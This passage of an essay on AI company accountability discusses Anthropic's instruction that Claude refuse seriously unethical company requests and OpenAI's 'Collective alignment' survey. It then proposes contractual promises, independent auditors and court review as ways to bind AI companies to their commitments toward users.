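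Anthropic has tried to create an unusual check on itself by telling Claude to refuse if the company asks it to do something seriously unethical. A model that reliably refused would make some abuses harder. But Anthropic trains the model and can train its successor differently, so the company still controls the check.

OpenAI partly concedes the point about authority in *Collective alignment* (2025), which opens by stating that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. The company compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, found that they largely agreed with it, and made some changes where they didn't. This is better than asking nobody, but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to adopt, and the people it surveyed could not overrule it.

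Even an enforceable duty doesn't give a company the right to hold power. A user's consent can give it that right over her own affairs, and fiduciary duties can then protect her in the many decisions she never sees. Power over everyone else needs another basis, such as democratic authorisation.

A company that wanted to bind itself more firmly could put its promises into its contract with each user. It could agree not to weaken those promises without the user's consent, to let an auditor it can't dismiss inspect its training records, and to hand over any profit it makes by breaking its promises. A user such as Ana could then ask a court to judge whether the company had kept them.
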